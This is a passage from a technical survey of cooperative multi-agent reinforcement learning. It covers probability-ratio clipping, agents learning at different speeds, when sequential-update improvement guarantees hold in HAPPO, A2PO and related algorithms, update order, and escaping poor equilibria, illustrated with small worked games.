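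The division works because the error is bowl-shaped. If all three agents move a third of the way, they reach the average of three joint policies. In each of these, one agent has moved all the way and the other two haven't moved. Each is at least as good as the old joint policy, and the bowl shape means their average is too.

Returns in most games don't have this shape. In the game that rewards the two agents for choosing different actions, both start by playing action 1 with probability 0.3, and each agent's best reply is to always play action 1. If both move halfway towards that reply, the probability rises to 0.65 and the return drops from 0.75 to 0.49. The rule determines how the agents share a total change, but not how large that total may be.

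Sun and colleagues tested clipping in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit. On a map with five agents, clipping at 0.1 didn't keep the probability ratios below 1.1, and some exceeded 1.2. With clipping at 0.3, the ratios reached 1.6. The ratios spread further as the algorithm made more passes over the same data.

Clipping still considerably limited how much the policies changed. In the first round of training, the average shift in each agent's action probabilities stayed below 0.2 with clipping at 0.1. Without clipping, these averages were spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8. The total shift over all agents grew almost in proportion to their number, so the same clipping range permits a much larger joint change in a larger team.

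On four maps, a clipping value of 0.1 worked better than larger values, and runs at 0.5 and 1.0 soon stopped improving, especially with 10 or 27 agents. For those two teams, Sun and colleagues recommend values between 0.03 and 0.08. With five or eight agents, 0.01 was too small for the policies to improve much. These results support tuning the clipping range to the team's size, but not a strict 1/*N* rule. In their own comparison of IPPO with MAPPO, Sun and colleagues used 0.1 for a team of ten as well as for smaller teams.

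They also tried clipping the joint ratio, which is the product of all the agents' ratios. This gave better results than independent clipping with both 10 and 27 agents, and the gap widened when they raised the clipping value from 0.1 to 0.5. But using the same value for both methods favours joint clipping, because it limits the agents' combined change much more tightly. If 27 agents each have a ratio of 1.1, for example, the joint ratio is about 13. Joint clipping might have done better because its steps were smaller, and a fair test would make the total change equal under both methods.

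Clipping the joint ratio does not limit each agent's ratio separately. If one agent's ratio is 1.25 and another's is 0.8, the joint ratio is 1, so it is not clipped even though both policies have changed.

### Letting some agents learn faster than others

Simultaneous learners can also disrupt one another less by learning at different speeds. In the extreme case, one agent learns so slowly that the others learn alongside an almost fixed policy, which is close to updating in turn.

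Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this works in two-player zero-sum Markov games. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards, but not the opponent's actions. The fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect learns against an opponent that always exploits its weaknesses. To reduce the slow player's average error to ε, the proof uses learning rates proportional to ε^10.5 for the slow player and ε^6 for the fast one. At ε = 0.1, the slow player would learn roughly 30,000 times more slowly, although Daskalakis and colleagues say they did not try to find the best exponents.

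The guarantee covers only the slow player. For example, suppose both players in matching pennies take small gradient steps, and one learns 100 times more slowly than the other. The fast player ends up switching between always left and always right. Whenever the slow player favors one side, the fast player exploits this and pushes it back, so the slow player's probability of choosing left stays within about 0.05 of one half. The slow player's policy is therefore close to equilibrium in every round, but the fast player's is usually bad. To get good policies for both, the designer can run the procedure again with the roles reversed.

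The players also have to agree beforehand which of them will update more slowly. Ding and colleagues identified a class of independent learning methods that converge in both zero-sum and cooperative Markov games, even if the players don't know which kind they are playing. Some other methods use different speeds within each agent instead of between agents. In *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (2022), every agent updates its policy more slowly than its value estimates, whereas in a related method for zero-sum games, agents update their value estimates more slowly than their policies.

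For teams, Nekoei and colleagues have one agent learn at a fast rate and the rest at a slow one, and after a set number of training steps the next agent becomes the fast learner. Equal rates give ordinary simultaneous learning, and a slow rate of zero gives sequential learning. With a slow rate in between, all agents learn from their experience while most of each agent's environment changes slowly.

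The experiments covered 12 cooperative tasks, including StarCraft battles and warehouse robots, with five runs each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.534 for IPPO to 0.599 for the two-speed version, and the median rose from 0.578 to 0.714. Independent Q-learning improved from 0.363 to 0.404 with two speeds. Purely sequential Q-learning beat simultaneous Q-learning on some tasks, but the two-speed version beat both on almost all of them.

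Part of the gain may come from tuning, since the new method has a second learning rate and a switching period to adjust. To check this, Nekoei and colleagues gave two-speed and ordinary Q-learning 50 trials each to find good settings, and the two-speed version still did better on 7 of 10 tasks. Their convergence proof doesn't cover agents that keep switching speeds, only the sequential extreme in which each agent in turn learns a full best response while the others stay fixed.

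## Where do practical algorithms lose the guarantee?

All the guarantees so far for a team with a shared goal assume exact knowledge of advantages or gradients, and most also require small steps. HATRPO, HAPPO and related algorithms take much larger steps and learn from samples. Agents that update late in a round have the hardest task, because more of their teammates have changed policy since the data were collected.

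### How small the permitted steps are

HATRL's bound guarantees improvement only if the agents' surrogate gains exceed *C* times their total KL divergence. With γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, *C* is 39,600, so a surrogate gain of 1 is enough only if the total KL divergence is below about 0.000025.

Taking larger steps to earn a larger gain doesn't help. An update with KL divergence *D* shifts at most √(*D*/2) of probability, so one agent's gain is at most $2A_{\max}\sqrt{D/2}/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty grows faster than this and overtakes it at

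$$D = \frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{8\gamma^2}$$

Beyond this value, the bound cannot show an improvement for that agent, however good its new policy is.

| Discount factor γ | *C*, if the largest advantage is 1 | Largest useful KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 360 | 0.0015 |
| 0.95 | 1,520 | 0.00035 |
| 0.99 | 39,600 | 0.000013 |
| 0.999 | 3,996,000 | 0.00000013 |

The next table compares the limits used in practice with the bound at γ = 0.99. The clipping row assumes an agent that starts with two equally likely actions and raises the probability of one to 60%.

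| Limit on one agent's update | KL divergence | Largest possible gain | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HATRPO on simulated robots, strictest | 0.0001 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| HATRPO on simulated robots, loosest | 0.001 | 4.5 | 39.6 |
| Clipping at 0.2 | 0.020 | 20 | 808 |
| HATRPO on StarCraft | 0.06 | 34.6 | 2,376 |

Even the strictest limit is about eight times too loose. The long horizon is the main reason, since at γ = 0.9 both robot limits would fall within the useful range. When the penalty is larger than the gain, the theorem no longer rules out a fall in the return. The return may not fall in practice, because the bound allows for the worst possible environment.

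Learning would be slow if the algorithm obeyed the bound. Suppose an agent with two equally likely actions must learn to pick the better one 90% of the time. If the two actions' advantages start at $+A_{\max}$ and $-A_{\max}$ in every state, this takes more than 300 rounds. If they start at a hundredth of that size, it takes more than 30,000.

### What the substitutes leave out

HATRPO limits the average KL divergence across states, while the bound uses the largest KL divergence in any state. Suppose an agent raises an action's probability from 50% to 99% in a state that accounts for one in a thousand visits. The KL divergence there is 1.6, but it adds only 0.0016 to the average. If the team's new policies lead to that state more often, a change that barely affected the average can matter a great deal.

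Practical algorithms also weaken the guarantee by estimating advantages. If every estimate is within *e* of the true advantage, an agent that shifts α of probability can misjudge its surrogate gain by up to $2\alpha e/(1-\gamma)$. Smaller steps don't reduce this error relative to the gain, because both shrink in proportion to α. As a team approaches an equilibrium, the remaining advantages become small but the sampling noise persists, so more of the updates follow noise. The constant *C* also depends on the largest advantage over all states and joint actions, which an algorithm can't determine from a sample.

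HAPPO goes further and replaces the KL divergence limit with clipping. In Sun and colleagues' measurements, clipping often failed to keep the probability ratios within the set range.

### Later agents and stale data

HAPPO's factor *M* corrects for earlier agents' policy changes only in the current state. Their policy changes in later states can turn a good action into a bad one, or the reverse.

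Suppose agent 2 first chooses whether to stop, which gives the team a reward of 1, or continue. If it continues, agent 1 chooses between an action with a reward of 1.9 and one with a reward of 0. Rewards are undiscounted, and both agents start by choosing each option half the time. Continuing then has an expected return of 0.95, slightly less than stopping, and the team's overall expected return is 0.975.

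Agent 1 updates first and raises the probability of the good action to 0.6, which raises the value of continuing to 1.14 and the return to 1.07. But agent 2 still estimates that value at 0.95 from its old data, so it lowers its probability of continuing to 0.4, and the return falls to 1.056. With up-to-date values, it would have raised that probability to 0.6, for a return of 1.084. The round still improves the return overall, as the joint guarantee requires, but agent 2's update undoes part of agent 1's gain.

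Wang and colleagues express this problem as a bound. They first consider an agent that updates in turn but uses the advantages of the old joint policy. The possible error in agent *i*'s surrogate includes the term

$$\frac{2A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{j<i}\alpha_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the most probability that agent *j*'s update shifts in any state. They call this term uncontrollable because it depends only on the earlier agents' updates. With γ = 0.99 and ten agents that each shift 0.0005, the term reaches $0.9A_{\max}$ for the last agent, whose own gain can be at most $0.1A_{\max}$. The corresponding term for HAPPO is twice as large, so they conclude that HAPPO has no guarantee for a single agent's update.

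For HAPPO, this bound is looser than necessary. If the last agent keeps its old policy, the return doesn't change and the agent's surrogate gain is zero, so the error is zero, but the bound still allows an error of $1.8A_{\max}$. A tighter proof would give a bound proportional to the agent's own step multiplied by the earlier agents' steps. The conclusion would still stand, because the agent's gain is also proportional to its own step. In the example, every move towards stopping, however small, lowers the return.

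### Correcting the old data

A2PO, or agent-by-agent policy optimization, is Wang and colleagues' attempt to restore a guarantee for each agent. Before each agent updates, the algorithm re-estimates the advantages as though the earlier agents' new policies had been in place throughout the rollout:

$$\hat A_t = e_t + \sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^k\left(\prod_{j=1}^{k}\lambda\,\min(1,\rho_{t+j})\right)e_{t+k}$$

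Here $e_t$ is the reward at time *t* plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. The ratio $\rho$ is the new probability of the joint action taken at a later step divided by its old probability. A later outcome counts for less if the earlier agents have become less likely to produce it. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to steps further ahead. Capping the ratio at 1 stops the product from growing without limit.

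In the example, with λ = 1, the correction raises the estimated value of continuing from 0.95 to 1.045. This is below the true value of 1.14 because the cap prevents the good outcome from counting the full 1.2 times, but it is above 1, so agent 2 makes the right choice. If the good action paid 1.8, the correction would raise the estimate only from 0.90 to 0.99, and agent 2 would still move towards stopping, even though the true value of continuing would be 1.08.

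A2PO's bound includes this remaining error as a term ξ/(1 − γ) for each agent, where ξ is the largest error in the corrected advantages over all states and joint actions. At γ = 0.99, an agent that shifts 0.0005 of probability can gain at most $0.1A_{\max}$, so ξ must be below $0.001A_{\max}$ for the bound to be useful. Wang and colleagues argue that ξ shrinks as the value estimates improve, but an algorithm can't measure ξ during training.

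Adding the correction to HAPPO improved results significantly, although A2PO still did better. By the end of training, A2PO matched or beat a version of PPO that collects a fresh rollout for every agent. Applying a similar correction to all agents in two simultaneous algorithms brought no general improvement, which suggests that the correction addresses a problem specific to sequential updates.

### Comparing the bounds

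Wang and colleagues compare five algorithms by how far the true return can differ from the surrogate after a full round. Four of the bounds have the same form:

$$\frac{4A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{i}\alpha_i\cdot\frac{\gamma S_i}{1-\gamma+\gamma S_i}$$

The bounds differ in $S_i$, the total policy shift that counts against agent *i*. MAPPO's bound lacks the last fraction, which is always below 1, and A2PO's bound adds the correction errors. CoPPO (coordinated PPO) is a simultaneous algorithm that weights each agent's data by all the other agents' probability ratios. The last column gives the result for ten agents whose policies each shift by 0.0005, with γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1.

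| Algorithm | Updates | Shift that counts against agent *i* | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a fresh rollout for each agent | Sequential | Its own | 0.09 |
| A2PO | Sequential | Its own and earlier agents' | 0.41 plus correction errors |
| HAPPO | Sequential | All agents' | 0.66 |
| CoPPO | Simultaneous | All agents' | 0.66 |
| MAPPO | Simultaneous | Not applicable | 2.00 |

The agents' combined surrogate gain is at most 1 here, which is too small for MAPPO's bound to show an improvement. This is true in every case, because the bound's error term is always twice the largest possible gain.

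HAPPO and CoPPO have the same bound despite their different update schedules, because both surrogates include the other agents' changes. MAPPO's surrogate omits these changes, but with such small steps the omission adds at most 0.0045 to the error, based on the pairwise cross terms from the analysis of simultaneous updates. Most of MAPPO's apparent disadvantage therefore comes from its loose proof, and a tighter one could lower its bound from 2.00 to 0.67.

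A2PO's bound is tighter than HAPPO's only if its ten correction errors add up to less than 0.0025. Wang and colleagues give a sufficient condition on each agent's error, but the last agent can't meet it because its error would have to be negative.

### Products of many ratios

HAPPO's factor *M* contains the product of all the earlier agents' probability ratios. If nine agents have each raised an action's probability from 50% to 60%, a sample in which all nine took that action gets a weight of 1.2⁹, or about 5.2, while one in which none did gets 0.8⁹, or about 0.13. The weights still average 1, so they don't bias the estimate, but a few samples count for much more than the rest.

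Le and Ta show how severe this can be with a team that earns 1 if at least half of its agents choose action 1 and loses 1 otherwise. The agents start by choosing actions at random and make large updates. They all prefer action 1, so their ratios rise together. The average squared weight grows at least as fast as $1.5^{m-1}/2$, where *m* is the agent's place in the order, and is at least 328 for the seventeenth agent.

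They also measured the variance of HAPPO's weighted advantages on simulated robots whose joints are controlled by separate agents. The maximum variance ranged from about 10 to 100 on robots with six or eight agents and exceeded a million on a humanoid with 17. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, a common clipping range, the product of 16 ratios would be at most 18.5, and advantages with an initial variance of 1 would have a weighted variance of at most about 342. If HAPPO used this range, many ratios must have fallen outside it.

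Le and Ta add their cap on the product to HAPPO and call the result clip-HAPPO. It still reduces the weight of experience that has become less likely but no longer increases the weight of experience that has become more likely. With the cap, the variance stayed around 1 and tended to fall for later agents.

The cap biases the estimate, which adds a term to the improvement bound. In the worst case, that term is as large as the one for ignoring the earlier agents' changes altogether. In the game that rewards two agents for choosing different actions, agent 2 turned away from action 1 in the second round when it used the full weights. With the cap, it still follows agent 1 in that round, and the agents separate only in the third.

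In tests with at least three runs per setting, clip-HAPPO did best overall on nine robot tasks and won two of three very hard StarCraft battles. It also avoided the instability that HAPPO showed in a battle with 27 agents, although MAPPO did slightly better there. If lower variance explains these gains, they should be greater when each update has less data. Clip-HAPPO beat HAPPO on five of six tasks with half the usual number of parallel simulations, and on four with a quarter. These counts don't show the expected trend, though six tasks are too few to rule it out. Le and Ta note that high-variance updates don't always destabilise training and sometimes help exploration.

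A2PO handles the same problem by clipping twice. It first limits the earlier agents' combined ratio to half the usual range, so with a clipping value of 0.2, a product of 5.2 counts as 1.1. The Multi-Agent Transformer instead lets each agent see the earlier agents' actions before choosing its own. Its policies don't need these weights, but the agents can't act independently after training.

### Shared networks and partial observations

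The theorems rule out parameter sharing because one agent's update would also change agents that have not yet been updated. *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this "policy updating baseline drift". In its example, the first and third agents share a network and the second has its own. Updating the first agent therefore also changes the third agent's policy. When the algorithm reaches the third agent, that policy is no longer the one that collected the data, so the algorithm calculates its correction from the wrong starting point.

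Many experiments use shared networks anyway, because they work well for teams of similar agents. Wang and colleagues used them in their StarCraft tests, although their proofs for MAPPO, CoPPO and HAPPO exclude shared networks. In Le and Ta's tests with shared networks, HAPPO was the least stable of four algorithms and failed to converge in some runs.

The proofs also assume that every agent sees the full state, but HATRL's bound doesn't require this. An agent that sees only part of the state can still keep its old policy, so the return can't fall if the agent knows its average advantage exactly and subtracts the penalty from it when choosing an update. The mirror-learning proof, which allows large steps, does require the full state because it relies on each agent being able to choose its action probabilities separately in each state.

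Suppose two states look the same to an agent, and an action has an advantage of +1 in the first and −1 in the second. If the team spends 60% of its time in the first state and 40% in the second, the action's average advantage is +0.2. But if taking the action leads the team to spend 70% of its time in the second state, the average becomes −0.4. If the agent could tell the states apart, it would take the action only in the first and could not do worse. Because it can't, its only protection is to change its policy in small steps.

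### Objections to updating in turn

Zhou and colleagues argue that sequential updates create only "fragmented" stability, because the environment is stable for one agent at a time while the joint policy keeps changing. They also object that agents learn about one another's changes passively, by collecting new experience.

The first objection is correct that early agents don't know what later agents will do, but HATRL's guarantee only requires each agent to make its own term in the bound non-negative. In HAPPO, the second objection doesn't apply to changes in earlier agents' action probabilities, because later agents receive the exact probability ratios before any new rollout. It does apply to the effects of those changes in later states, which A2PO only partly corrects.

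As an alternative, Zhou and colleagues propose GRASP, which keeps updates simultaneous and adds a shared "consensus" direction to every agent's gradient. This direction is the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the agents' gradients. In the two-number game, the gradients are 0.25 and −0.25, so the consensus direction is zero and GRASP makes the same simultaneous update as before. Small simultaneous steps raise the shared return in this game, even though Zhou and colleagues interpret a zero consensus direction as an equilibrium that no joint change can improve on for everyone.

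The GRASP paper also states that clipping keeps the method within a trust region and so preserves monotonic improvement. But besides the usual weakness of clipping, GRASP adds the consensus direction outside the clipped objective, so this term can keep changing a policy after clipping has reduced the rest of the gradient to zero.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* encourages agents to explore as long as the team's return doesn't fall below that of a reference policy. All agents update simultaneously from this reference, so they judge their changes against the same standard. If they took turns, each update would change the joint policy before the next agent's turn. The paper suggests that intermediate references and off-policy corrections could make sequential updates possible.

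Intermediate references are necessary only if every update has to preserve the return. HATRL keeps the old joint policy as its reference for the whole round and still guarantees the final result. A shared reference does not remove the error from stale states, however. The HATRL paper's bound on that error grows with the number of agents. For the ten agents in the table above, it is 1.98, compared with 0.66 for Wang and colleagues' bound on the same quantity.

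Updating agents in turn also takes longer. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SrSv*, warn that HAPPO and A2PO may become too slow with many agents. Wang and colleagues divided larger teams into blocks to keep A2PO's training time comparable to that of other algorithms.

### Which claims have a proof

Several papers prove monotonic improvement for idealised updates. *SeeUPO* (2026), on training AI agents over several turns, restates Zhong and colleagues' mirror-learning theorem and its conditions, including the requirement that each agent be free to change its policy at least slightly in any direction. *HCPO* (2025) gives a similar proof for a team with a "conductor", whose choice the agents take into account when they act. The conductor updates first, then the agents update in turn.

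Other papers claim the guarantee for algorithms as used in practice. Wan and colleagues, for instance, credit HAPPO, A2PO and the Multi-Agent Transformer with monotonic improvement without mentioning exact advantages. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) states that sequential updates "support monotonic policy improvement". However, its printed objective lacks an explicit factor for the earlier agents' changes, the factor that connects HAPPO to the theorem.

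| Status | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The return never falls over a round in HATRL, *HCPO* and the mirror-learning versions of HATRPO and HAPPO | Exact advantages and exact maximisation |
| Proved with an error term | An agent's update in A2PO raises the return | A gain larger than the penalty and the correction error combined |
| Approximated | HATRPO, HAPPO, A2PO and clip-HAPPO improve monotonically when run with neural networks | Similarity to a proved method, with sampled data and larger steps |
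| Only observed | GRASP improves monotonically because of clipping | Good benchmark results |

Benchmark results are weak evidence of monotonic improvement. A learning curve averaged over several runs can rise smoothly even if the return often falls during individual runs. A direct test would evaluate the joint policy before and after every round. If a team wins about 90% of its games, detecting a drop of one percentage point would take roughly 7,200 games with each version of the policy.

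## Does it matter which agent updates first, and where does learning end?

HATRL's improvement guarantee holds for any update order. The order can still affect how fast the team learns, how far each agent may move in a round, and which equilibrium the team reaches. The effect on the equilibrium lasts longest, because a team that never accepts a lower return may be unable to leave a poor equilibrium.

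### When the order decides the result

In the two-number game, which starts from means of −0.25 and 0.25, both means end up positive if agent 1 updates first and negative if agent 2 does. The team's return is the same either way.

A small bonus for positive numbers breaks the tie. Suppose the reward also includes 0.2 times the sum of the two numbers, and the means must stay between −2 and 2. The return is then

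$$J = \mu_1\mu_2 + 0.2\,(\mu_1+\mu_2)$$

| First to update | Means after one round | Return after one round | Final means | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.75, 1.25 | 1.34 | 2, 2 | 4.8 |
| Agent 2 | −1.25, −0.75 | 0.54 | −2, −2 | 3.2 |

Both end points are Nash equilibria, and the return rises in every round on the way to either. The update order in the first round determines which one the agents reach, because after that round both means are on the same side of zero and no later order can put them on opposite sides. HATRL's equilibrium theorem relies on shuffling the update order, which here makes final returns of 4.8 and 3.2 equally likely.

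*Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents that update early may dominate the outcome. In this game, the first agent to update instead gives way to the one that waits. Early agents do dominate when the team has to divide up roles. In a game from *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026), two agents start at action A and earn 0. They earn 1 if exactly one switches to B, and −10 if both do. Whichever agent updates first switches to B, and the other then stays at A.

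In the climbing game, by contrast, the order affected only how soon the team reached its equilibrium.

### Rules for choosing the order

Wang and colleagues treat sequential updating as block coordinate ascent, a method that maximises a function by changing one group of variables at a time while the rest stay fixed. Each agent's policy is one block. The blocks can be updated in the same order every round (a cyclic rule) or in a shuffled order (a random rule). A greedy rule instead selects the block expected to bring the most progress, which Wang and colleagues measure by the average absolute value of an agent's advantages.

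Greedy selection is meant to speed up learning, but it can lead to the worse equilibrium. If agent 1's starting mean in the game with the bonus is moved to −0.75, the return has a slope of 0.45 for agent 1 and −0.55 for agent 2, so the greedy rule picks agent 2 and the team ends at 3.2. The team would have reached 4.8 if agent 1 had updated first.

Wang and colleagues also worry that a purely greedy rule makes learning settle too early. A2PO therefore uses a semi-greedy rule, which alternates between greedy and random picks. To save computation, their program ranks the agents once per round instead of re-estimating the advantages after every update. When they compared the four rules, semi-greedy selection did best on every task shown. The choice of rule mattered less when the agents were similar or symmetric, which is expected if swapping them changes little. Wang and colleagues leave a theoretical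 analysis of the rules to future work.

*Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* proposes HATRPO-G, which ranks agents by their estimated gain per unit of KL divergence. This favours agents that gain more from a given policy change, but it also favours agents that take smaller steps. For small steps, the gain is proportional to the step size and the KL divergence to its square, so an agent that moves half as far scores about twice as high. The ranking compares agents fairly only if they all move by similar amounts.

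The order can also matter within one agent's update. In *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), several critics update each agent in turn, starting with the one that evaluates the fewest agents. The critic that evaluates the most agents comes last, so the next agent responds to the most cooperative version of its teammate.

Update order has a much larger effect when the "agents" act one after another. *SeeUPO* trains a single language model on multi-turn tasks and treats each turn as an agent. Later turns can see what happened in earlier ones, which allows backward induction, where the best last move is found for every situation, then the best move before it, and so on. The method therefore updates the last turn first. With Qwen3-14B, success rates averaged over two tool-use benchmarks were 60.8% in this reverse order, 55.2% in natural order and 42.3% in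 random order.

The result fits the argument for backward induction, but that argument depends on later turns already being optimal when an earlier one updates, and one round of clipped updates doesn't achieve that. The theorem on monotonic improvement covers all three orders equally, so it can't explain why random order did so badly. Its assumptions also don't hold here, because all the turns share one network. Most of the gap between random and reverse order comes from AppWorld, where they scored 33.3% and 63.6%. On the other benchmark they scored 51.3% and 58.0%.

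### How far each agent may move

A2PO gives agents that update early a narrower clipping range. The range for the *k*-th of *n* agents is

$$\epsilon_k = \epsilon\left(c + (1-c)\,\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

where ε is the base value and *c* is a constant, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.5 in all their tasks. With ε = 0.2 and four agents, the ranges are 0.125, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.2.

A change by the first agent makes the old data less accurate for all three agents after it, while a change by the last agent affects nobody else's update in that round. Early changes also use up some of the later agents' room to move. A2PO clips the product of an agent's own probability ratio and the combined ratio of the agents before it. With a range of 0.2, if the earlier agents have made their part of a joint action 10% more likely, the next agent can raise its own ratio only to 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09, before the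 incentive disappears. (Who uses up a shared allowance matters even more when the allowance is a budget for harm.)

Adaptive clipping improved A2PO's results, though again less clearly for similar agents. It also reduces the average clipping range, from 0.2 to about 0.16 in the four-agent example, so part of the improvement may come from smaller steps. A fair test would compare A2PO with and without adaptive clipping at the same average range. Adaptive clipping also works against greedy selection, which puts the agent with the strongest learning signal first, where the range is narrowest.

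### Updating in batches

Updating agents in batches is a compromise between simultaneous and sequential updates. Agents in the same batch update simultaneously, and the batches update one after another. Wang and colleagues suggest splitting ten agents into batches of three, three and four, which reduces ten updates per round to three. On six tasks, A2PO took between 1.05 and 1.6 times as long to train as MAPPO.

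The gain in speed is safe only if agents in the same batch hardly affect one another. Suppose four agents play two separate two-number games, with agents 1 and 2 in one and agents 3 and 4 in the other, and the team earns the sum. The return starts at −0.125. If agents 1 and 3 update together, followed by agents 2 and 4, it rises to 1.875, as it would if all four took turns. If agents 1 and 2 update together, followed by agents 3 and 4, it falls to −1.125, as it would if all four updated together.

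*B2MAPO* (2024) tries to learn suitable batches. It estimates which agents depend on each other, represents these dependencies as a graph, and derives the batches and their order from the graph. The paper states that with correct batches, the order doesn't affect the guarantee of joint improvement, but that the dependencies are very hard to obtain in practice. Even with correct batches, the order can determine which equilibrium the team reaches, as it does in the game with the bonus.

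### A trap that no order avoids

In some games, the team ends at a poor equilibrium whichever agent updates first. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses a game in which two agents earn a positive reward only if they choose the same action. Matsunaga and colleagues use the same game.

| | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 1 plays B | Agent 1 plays C |
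|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays A | 5 | −20 | −20 |
| Agent 2 plays B | −20 | 10 | −20 |
| Agent 2 plays C | −20 | −20 | 20 |

All three matching pairs are Nash equilibria. Each agent starts by playing A with probability 0.6 and B and C with probability 0.2 each. Against such a partner, the average payoff is −5 for A, −14 for B and −12 for C. Agents that update simultaneously therefore both shift towards A and end at (A, A), with a payoff of 5.

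Taking turns only speeds this up. Suppose agent 1 goes first and raises its probability of A to 0.72, leaving 0.14 each for B and C. For agent 2, A is now worth −2 and C is worth −14.4, so A's lead over C grows from 7 to 12.4. Liu and colleagues show by exact calculation that MAPPO and HAPPO both end at (A, A).

The penalty for a mismatch keeps the agents from moving towards C. If the reward for a mismatch were 0 instead of −20, C would be worth 4 at the start and A only 3, so both agents would move towards C. The outcome also depends on the agents' starting policies. Matsunaga and colleagues write that these methods reach (C, C) only if the agents start with a high probability of C, but one third is enough when all three actions are equally likely, because C is then worth −6.7, more than either alternative.

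Once the team is at (A, A), monotonic improvement keeps it there. An agent that switches to C alone lowers the payoff from 5 to −20, so a method that changes one agent at a time and never accepts a lower return can't take that step. Small simultaneous steps don't help either. If both agents move a probability *x* from A to C, the return is

$$5 - 50x + 65x^2$$

which stays below 5 until *x* exceeds 0.77. A trust region that allows only small changes therefore also keeps the team in place. Wang and colleagues accept that sequential methods such as A2PO and HAPPO can get stuck at suboptimal policies.

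### Rewarding randomness

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, HASAC (heterogeneous-agent soft actor-critic), still updates the agents in turn but changes what they maximise. It adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. In a game that the agents play once, the objective is

$$J(\pi) + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\pi^i)$$

where $H(\pi^i)$ is the entropy of agent *i*'s policy and α, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. Learning now leads to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent plays every action with a probability proportional to exp(value/α). Better actions are more likely, but no action disappears completely. The agents keep trying C, which can be enough to pull them out of A.

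Liu and colleagues ran the 3×3 game at four temperatures. The average payoffs below follow from the final probabilities they report.

| Temperature α | Where the agents end | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A, A) | 5 |
| 5 | (C, C) | 20 |
| 10 | (C, C) 91% of the time | About 16.5 |
| 15 | (C, C) 56% of the time | About 3 |

At a temperature of 15, the agents mismatch so often that they earn less than they would by staying at (A, A). The useful range is narrow, and a team that doesn't know the payoffs can't locate it in advance, although HASAC can adjust the temperature α automatically.

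The success at α = 5 is also hard to reproduce by calculation. With exact updates from the same start, the first agent raises its probability of A to 0.71, and both agents end near A. Exact updates reach C at α = 7. Sampling noise or some other feature of the practical algorithm may have helped at α = 5.

HASAC has its own proof of monotonic improvement, but the proof applies to the return plus the entropy bonus. The return alone can fall from one round to the next, which allows the team to leave a poor equilibrium.

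### Exploring together

Part of the problem is that the agents explore independently. At the start of the 3×3 game, both play C in only 4% of rounds and exactly one plays it in 32%, so most of their experience with C comes from mismatches.

*HCPO* addresses this with a "conductor" that sends all the agents the same instruction. Both agents might play A under one instruction and C under another. The conductor can then compare 5 with 20 directly, and the team can switch from one to the other without playing mismatched actions in between.

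The agents still have to discover (C, C) under at least one instruction. If they start by choosing A with probability 0.6 under every instruction, they fall into the same trap whichever instruction they receive. After training, each agent follows its own local copy of the conductor, so the team doesn't need to communicate. If these copies choose instructions randomly and independently, the agents may follow different instructions.

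### Planning a reply to every choice

Matsunaga and colleagues' method, ACPO (agent-chained policy optimization), lets each agent plan how it would respond to different choices by its teammates. The agents still act simultaneously, but the algorithm treats them as committing one after another. Each agent commits to a probability distribution, φ, over its actions, and the agents after it take this distribution into account. An agent's belief, *b*, is what it knows about the earlier agents' commitments.

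Each agent has its own critic, and the critics form a chain. An agent's critic learns from the value that the next agent's critic predicts, and only the last agent's critic learns directly from the reward. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that the gradient of the shared return then splits into one term for each agent:

$$\nabla J \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi^i(\varphi^i\mid s, b^i)\;Q^i(s,b^i,\varphi^i)\right]$$

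Every agent can compute its own term, and the separate updates add up to one step on the joint gradient.

That property alone wouldn't let the team leave (A, A). Ordinary simultaneous gradient steps on a shared return also add up to a joint gradient step, and near (A, A) this gradient points back to A. The team can now leave because agent 2's policy can contain a separate reply to each choice by agent 1.

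Suppose both agents always play A. In the first round, the planning version of the method keeps agent 1 at A, because agent 2 would answer any action with A. Agent 2 then learns to match whatever agent 1 plays. In the second round, agent 1 compares payoffs of 5 for A, 10 for B and 20 for C and switches to C, and agent 2 matches it. The return stays at 5 in the first round and rises to 20 in the second, so it never falls. The trap therefore comes from combining monotonic improvement with partners whose policies stay fixed while an agent considers a change.

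The proof that this process reaches the best joint policy covers only the planning version, which improves every agent's reply to every possible belief, including beliefs that never arise in play. The last agent therefore needs a value for every joint action in every state, which is the requirement sequential updating was meant to avoid.

For large tasks, Matsunaga and colleagues test a version that uses PPO and neural networks. Its lead grew with team size in a warehouse simulation. This version omits the part of the gradient that captures how a change in one agent's policy affects the beliefs of the agents after it. In each state, agent 2 also trains only on the belief that agent 1's actual policy produces, so while agent 1 still leans towards A, agent 2 gets no practice at responding to a firm commitment to C. The 3×3 game result comes from the planning version, so it isn't evidence that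 the neural-network version escapes the trap.

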